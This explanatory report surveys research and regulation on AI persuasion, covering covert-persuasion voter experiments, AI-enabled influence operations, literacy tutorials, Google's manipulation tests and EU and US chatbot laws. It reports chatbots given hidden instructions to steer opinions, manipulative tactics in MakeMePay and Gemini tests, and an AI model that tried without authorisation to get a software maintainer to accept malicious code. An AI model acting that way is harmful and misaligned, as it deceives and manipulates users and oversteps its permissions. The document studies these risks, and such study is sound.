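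Deliberate steering would be more worrying. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny imagines someone asking a chatbot about dinner and being told that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. A clumsier version happened in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to answers about baseball and sinus treatments.

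### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla and colleagues tested whether a subtler attempt would work. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for another eight weeks:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** Hidden instructions told the chatbot to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally.
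- **One open conversation (632 people).** The chatbot had no such instructions, but at the end these people had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instructions, and the final conversation was about autumn.

| Measure | Covert persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three-question scale (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
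| Same scale, converted to a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for paying every adult $1,500 a month, yes or no | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point effect could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The estimate of the covert effect on the three-question scale is more precise and just about statistically significant. On that scale, the open conversation was about ten times as effective as eight weeks of covert persuasion, not 21 times.

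Opportunities for covert persuasion were rare, even though the researchers had chosen basic income, a subject connected to everyday questions about jobs and money. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the argument. Other political subjects would have given the chatbot even fewer opportunities, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

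Rarity doesn't explain the whole gap. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, their average change was about twice the overall figure:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open one, and they came while people were thinking about something else. Repetition didn't seem to help either. People were ranked by how many openings for persuasion their earlier chats suggested, and the top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

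Subtle persuasion worked better when people were already discussing the subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

The timing of the measurements favoured the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect within minutes, whereas some people had heard the covert arguments weeks before the final survey. A follow-up was planned for four weeks later, but the researchers dropped it because the covert effect was so small. It is unknown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. In the trials against expert persuaders, most of AI's effect had disappeared after several months. The lasting difference between the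 two methods may therefore be much smaller than ten to one.

The open conversation may also have been less persuasive than a typical survey experiment would suggest. In a separate test on Prolific, a single conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another, compared with 0.36 among the voters. Weeks of answering questions about basic income might have made the voters' opinions firmer, but Prolific volunteers could also be easier to persuade. Even the voters were an unusual group, since the researchers emailed 4.97 million people and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled.

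Users noticed some of the covert persuasion. Compared with the control group, they rated the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using or recommend it, but only by 0.12 to 0.14 points on five-point scales. Kalla and colleagues think that a company that tried this could lose customers, and that arguing more forcefully would make the attempt easier to detect. However, people in the covert group trusted the chatbot as much as the control group did, and didn't use it significantly less.

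The experiment is a good test of slipping a political argument into conversations about other things. It provides much less evidence about what would happen if a company biased a chatbot's answers to people who ask about politics. A voter who asks which candidate would lower her rent is already paying attention, and she may not notice which facts the chatbot leaves out. A company could also train a model to persuade, rather than just instructing it to, or change the sources it draws on.

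### Influence campaigns

Political campaigns and governments already use AI to influence the public, with little visible success so far. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report, from 2024, on covert operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

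Later operations reached more people. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know its purpose, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

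AI made the text and forgeries easy to produce, but these campaigns got their credibility and audience from a research centre and established outlets. An official denial is evidence that a claim spread, but not that many people believed it. OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, so these cases can't show how common or successful such campaigns are.

Tadepalli also looks for AI persuasion in the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. If the advertisements had worked, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. AI-generated advertisements also can't answer voters' objections, so their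 failure provides little evidence about how persuasive conversations with AI are.

### Weak evidence in both directions

Even a successful persuasion campaign might be undetectable in an election result. If AI conversations moved one voter in 200 from one party to the other, the gap between the parties would change by one percentage point, which a four-point polling error would hide. Kalla and colleagues couldn't distinguish a 1-point change in yes-or-no support from zero, even with a control group and more than 2,500 people in their final survey. An election has no control group. If both sides used equally good persuaders, many people could also change their minds in opposite directions without changing the result.

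The lack of visible effects is some evidence against very large ones, since someone would probably have noticed if AI could routinely move whole electorates by 10 or 20 points. But it is weak evidence that AI persuasion is safe, especially because the most capable models are new and campaigns are still learning to use them.

Experimental effects are also weak evidence of harm. They show what can happen once people start a conversation, often without hearing from the other side. Some participants who changed their minds may also have ended up with better-informed opinions. According to Huxiu's summary of the *Science* feature, Brendan Nyhan pointed out that earlier communication technologies caused similar fears, many of which proved exaggerated. The summary also reports that Robb Willer, a Stanford sociologist, thinks people may already be close to the limit of how far anyone can persuade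 them.

We can learn little from elections or opinion surveys about attempts to persuade one particular person. According to the AI Security Institute, an AI model in a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 tried to get the maintainer of a real open-source software project to accept malicious code. The model did this in pursuit of a technical task, without authorisation. People's limited attention offers little protection against such an attempt, because reviewing proposed code is part of a maintainer's job.

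## What would protect people from manipulation and blind trust?

Making people commit to an answer before they see an AI's advice reduces blind trust, but people dislike the extra effort. Restricting an AI to true statements makes it less able to mislead, though it can still be selective about which facts it presents. Many legal rules rely on telling people that they are talking to an AI, which does little for those who already know. Few measures deal with people's attachment to chatbots, or with companies that bias their own chatbots.

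A safeguard can target the message, what people believe about its source, how human the AI seems, or the user's habits. For example, a rule against invented evidence affects the message, while a label affects what people believe about its source. A safeguard aimed at one of these usually leaves the other three unchanged.

### Teaching people how AI works

Literacy training tries to get people into the habit of questioning what an AI tells them. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic, in which the user plays a language model in training. It has three stages, which follow the way developers train real models:

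1. **Pretraining.** Users predict the next word of a text. Some examples show how a model picks up stereotypes, such as assuming that a nurse is a woman.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Users answer questions by imitating sample answers. They also produce messages that try to persuade someone to lose weight.
3. **Reinforcement learning from human feedback.** Users pick the better of two acceptable replies, as judged by a reward model. This stage also shows how models persuade with emotional appeals and personal details.

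In December 2025 the researchers randomly assigned American volunteers to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 people in the final sample then talked with one of three chatbots running on GPT-4o. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children. The second used MakeMePay, an OpenAI test in which the chatbot tries to get money by any means and for no particular cause. The third helped people choose a hotel in New York and steered them by marking some hotels as "featured".

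The odds that a chatbot persuaded someone were 42% lower after the tutorial. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the share of people persuaded fell by less than 42%. In the MakeMePay test, 32.4% of the video group agreed to pay. Odds 42% lower would bring that down to about 22%:

0.324 ÷ 0.676 = 0.48, then 0.48 × 0.58 = 0.28, and 0.28 ÷ 1.28 = 0.22

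This is encouraging for a 15-minute lesson, but the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%. Participants also knew they wouldn't lose real money. They met the chatbot soon after the tutorial, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. People who took it rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55 out of 70 compared with 51, but these ratings didn't predict who resisted the chatbots. Trust in AI fell about as much in the control group, which watched a history video. Since the tutorial covered persuasion tactics, it may have worked mainly as a warning. A control group given a lesson on persuasion would have tested this better.

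The charity also persuaded fewer of the people who had taken the tutorial, so the tutorial seems to have made people resist good requests as well as bad ones. Fan and colleagues see some signs of better judgement. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave the charity more ($72 against $63) and the MakeMePay chatbot less ($43 against $61). But the MakeMePay comparison probably involves no more than about 15 people in either group.

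Knowledge may do less to change how human an AI seems. Díaz and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people automatically see human qualities in machines, even after someone has explained what the machines are.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A more direct way to change people's habits is to make them think before they accept an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose which ingredients to replace to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. A simulated AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice with an explanation, but they still followed it sometimes.

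Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most. These designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, so they may do the least for people most inclined to accept whatever a chatbot says.

Deciding before seeing an AI's advice can also make people reject good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who read scans with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional judgement first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI is very accurate, this can lead to more mistakes. Suppose it answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If deciding first saves a user from two of the five wrong answers but leads her to reject three right ones, she makes one more mistake overall. The method makes most sense where the AI is often wrong, or where accepting a wrong answer is much worse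 than rejecting a right one.

Recording an opinion before talking to an AI also offers little protection if the AI argues against it. In most of the persuasion experiments, people did this, and the AI still changed their opinion.

### Stated uncertainty and checkable sources

Developers can also have a model express uncertainty in its answers so that people know when to check them. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" helped people in an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people became better at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones when the wording reflected the model's internal confidence.

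Stating uncertainty protects users only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. If it hedges every answer, users can't tell which answers to doubt, and they may ignore good advice or stop noticing the warnings. Stated uncertainty also protects people only from honest mistakes, since someone using a model to deceive can tell it to sound certain.

Sources give people a way to check an answer. In a 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it supplied sources. But Yifan Ding and colleagues (2025) found that citations increased trust in a chatbot's answers even when those citations were random. Trust was lower when people checked the citations. A list of sources can therefore increase blind trust among people who never open the links.

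Checking sources takes time, so they are less useful in a fast conversation. Developers could limit how fast and how much an AI writes. Such limits removed the AI's lead over expert debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, but applying them generally would also make chatbots worse at explaining things. Instructing an AI to be truthful hinders honest users much less. In Costello and colleagues' study, this instruction greatly weakened the AI's case for conspiracy theories but barely affected its case against them.

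### A less humanlike manner

Removing a chatbot's name or face would probably do little to reduce blind trust, since humanlike features have had mixed effects on trust. The case for making chatbots less warm is stronger. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment, people liked the colder versions less and became less attached to them, but found them about as helpful as the warmer ones.

Warmth may also make a model less accurate. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) trained several language models to be warmer and found that their error rates rose, by 10 percentage points or more on some tasks. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. A less warm model might therefore give distressed people better information, though they might also be less willing to confide in it.

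A cold model can still gain people's trust by flattering them, so developers have to reduce flattery separately. Díaz and colleagues report that the industry has no accepted standards for humanlike features. Each company therefore has to decide how much warmth to remove, even though many users want more of it.

### How Google tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards when a model reaches a defined level. The company added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour through conversation in high-stakes settings, enough to make severe, large-scale harm more likely. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

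Before releasing a model that has reached this level, Google has to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body has to approve it. Safeguards might include further training, monitoring and action against users' accounts. If a rival's public model is just as capable and less well protected, the reviewers may take that into account, so one company's weak safeguards could help to justify another's.

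The threshold leaves out much of the harm that worries critics of humanlike design. A chatbot that makes a few thousand people dependent on it, or talks some of them into bad investments, might fall well short of severe harm on a large scale. The framework has a second, lower level for significant but less severe harm from biological and similar weapons, but it has no such level for manipulation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

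Akbulut and colleagues developed the company's tests and ran them on Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided imaginary savings between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. A third read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers also instructed it to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, and not to deceive the other half or make things up.

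The researchers used an AI judge to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. The judge found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the version told to manipulate was no better than the other at changing views on policy. Both versions did better than the cards on three of the four measures.

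These results suggest that counting manipulative phrases, though easy, can't replace measuring how people respond. A filter that removed such phrases might leave most of the persuasive effect intact. The results also varied by subject and country. On health, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference that people already had. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A model that seems harmless when it discusses policy with Americans could therefore be dangerous on another subject or in another country.

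Tests with simulated users can also mislead. Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o succeeded in up to 57% of MakeMePay conversations against another AI, but only 32% of the people in Fan and colleagues' video group agreed to pay.

Even tests on real people can't directly show whether a model has reached Google's threshold, because researchers can't ethically cause severe harm. They have to infer the danger from experiments with small bonuses and invented products. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says Google is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held beliefs, and plans to study sound, video and AI agents.

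Other 2026 safety reports cover manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to it, more than to either cyberattacks or weapons, and includes testing by outsiders. Its part on safeguards has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and weapons. Companies have no settled standard for these tests, so their results are hard to compare.

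### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In April 2025, OpenAI made the opposite choice to Google's and dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. The revised framework covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on rules against using its products to manipulate political views, and on investigating misuse such as influence operations.

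The evidence supports part of this reasoning. AI has had little visible effect on elections, and people can change their minds back, whereas deaths in an epidemic can't be reversed. But rules about use don't warn people when a model becomes more persuasive by accident, as GPT-4o may have done. Regular testing could detect such a change before release.

In 2025, OpenAI signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies that sign to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

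No company's framework or usage rules can control what people do with an open model once they have downloaded it, and even a small open model can be highly persuasive.

### What the law requires

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if a technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also prohibits AI systems that harmfully exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

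The ban covers techniques that have a distorting effect even if nobody intended it, so applying it doesn't require deciding what a language model intends. The requirement of significant harm is a larger obstacle to applying the ban, since small harms to many individuals could add up to a large harm to society, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. A chatbot that changes minds with well-chosen true facts would probably also fall outside the ban, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion.

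Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement should help against impersonation and invented life stories, especially because many models don't reliably disclose that they are AI. It will probably do less to weaken ordinary arguments, which persuaded people about as well with an AI label as without one.

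New York and California have laws specifically about companion chatbots:

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Telling users it is an AI | At the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours | If a reasonable person could think it was human |
| Extra rules for known minors | None | A reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human |
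| Suicidal users | Company must have a procedure | Company must have a procedure |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue |

The rules on suicide target a specific danger, but the reminders mostly address what people believe they are talking to. People who use a companion app generally know that it is software and can still become attached to it. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour each night would also never see a reminder that appears every three hours. An early version of California's bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that slot machines use to keep people playing. Legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill.

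In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services that would address users' habits much more directly. The draft would require companies to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to intervene when they show signs of dependence. A human would have to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. Companies could not design services with the goal of replacing social contact or creating dependence. They would also have to let users leave easily, which would rule out at least some of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues documented.

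Such rules have their own dangers. To detect dependence, a company has to monitor its users' emotions, and it would also learn when they are easiest to manipulate. The Chinese draft also prohibits content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, so the rules that protect users from companies would give the state more control over what a trusted companion may say.

### When the company is the manipulator

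A company that biased its own chatbot could comply with most of these measures. The chatbot could admit to being an AI, make only true claims and cite real sources, and still leave out facts that favoured one side. Google's framework treats manipulation as something that outsiders do with a model. The EU's ban might apply in extreme cases, but it would be hard to prove that a slightly biased answer about taxes caused significant harm.

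Outside scrutiny could help. Researchers can ask many chatbots the same political questions and compare which facts each one leaves out, although they can't see how a chatbot answers a user whose history it remembers. Companies can also publish the instructions they give their models, as xAI began to do after Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated answers. But published instructions don't reveal biases that come from training.

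Users can ask a chatbot from another company the same question, which might give them the opposing case that a private conversation lacks. This would work best if the two companies had different interests and their models didn't make the same errors. Users also have to want a second opinion, and those who trust a chatbot most have little reason to seek one.
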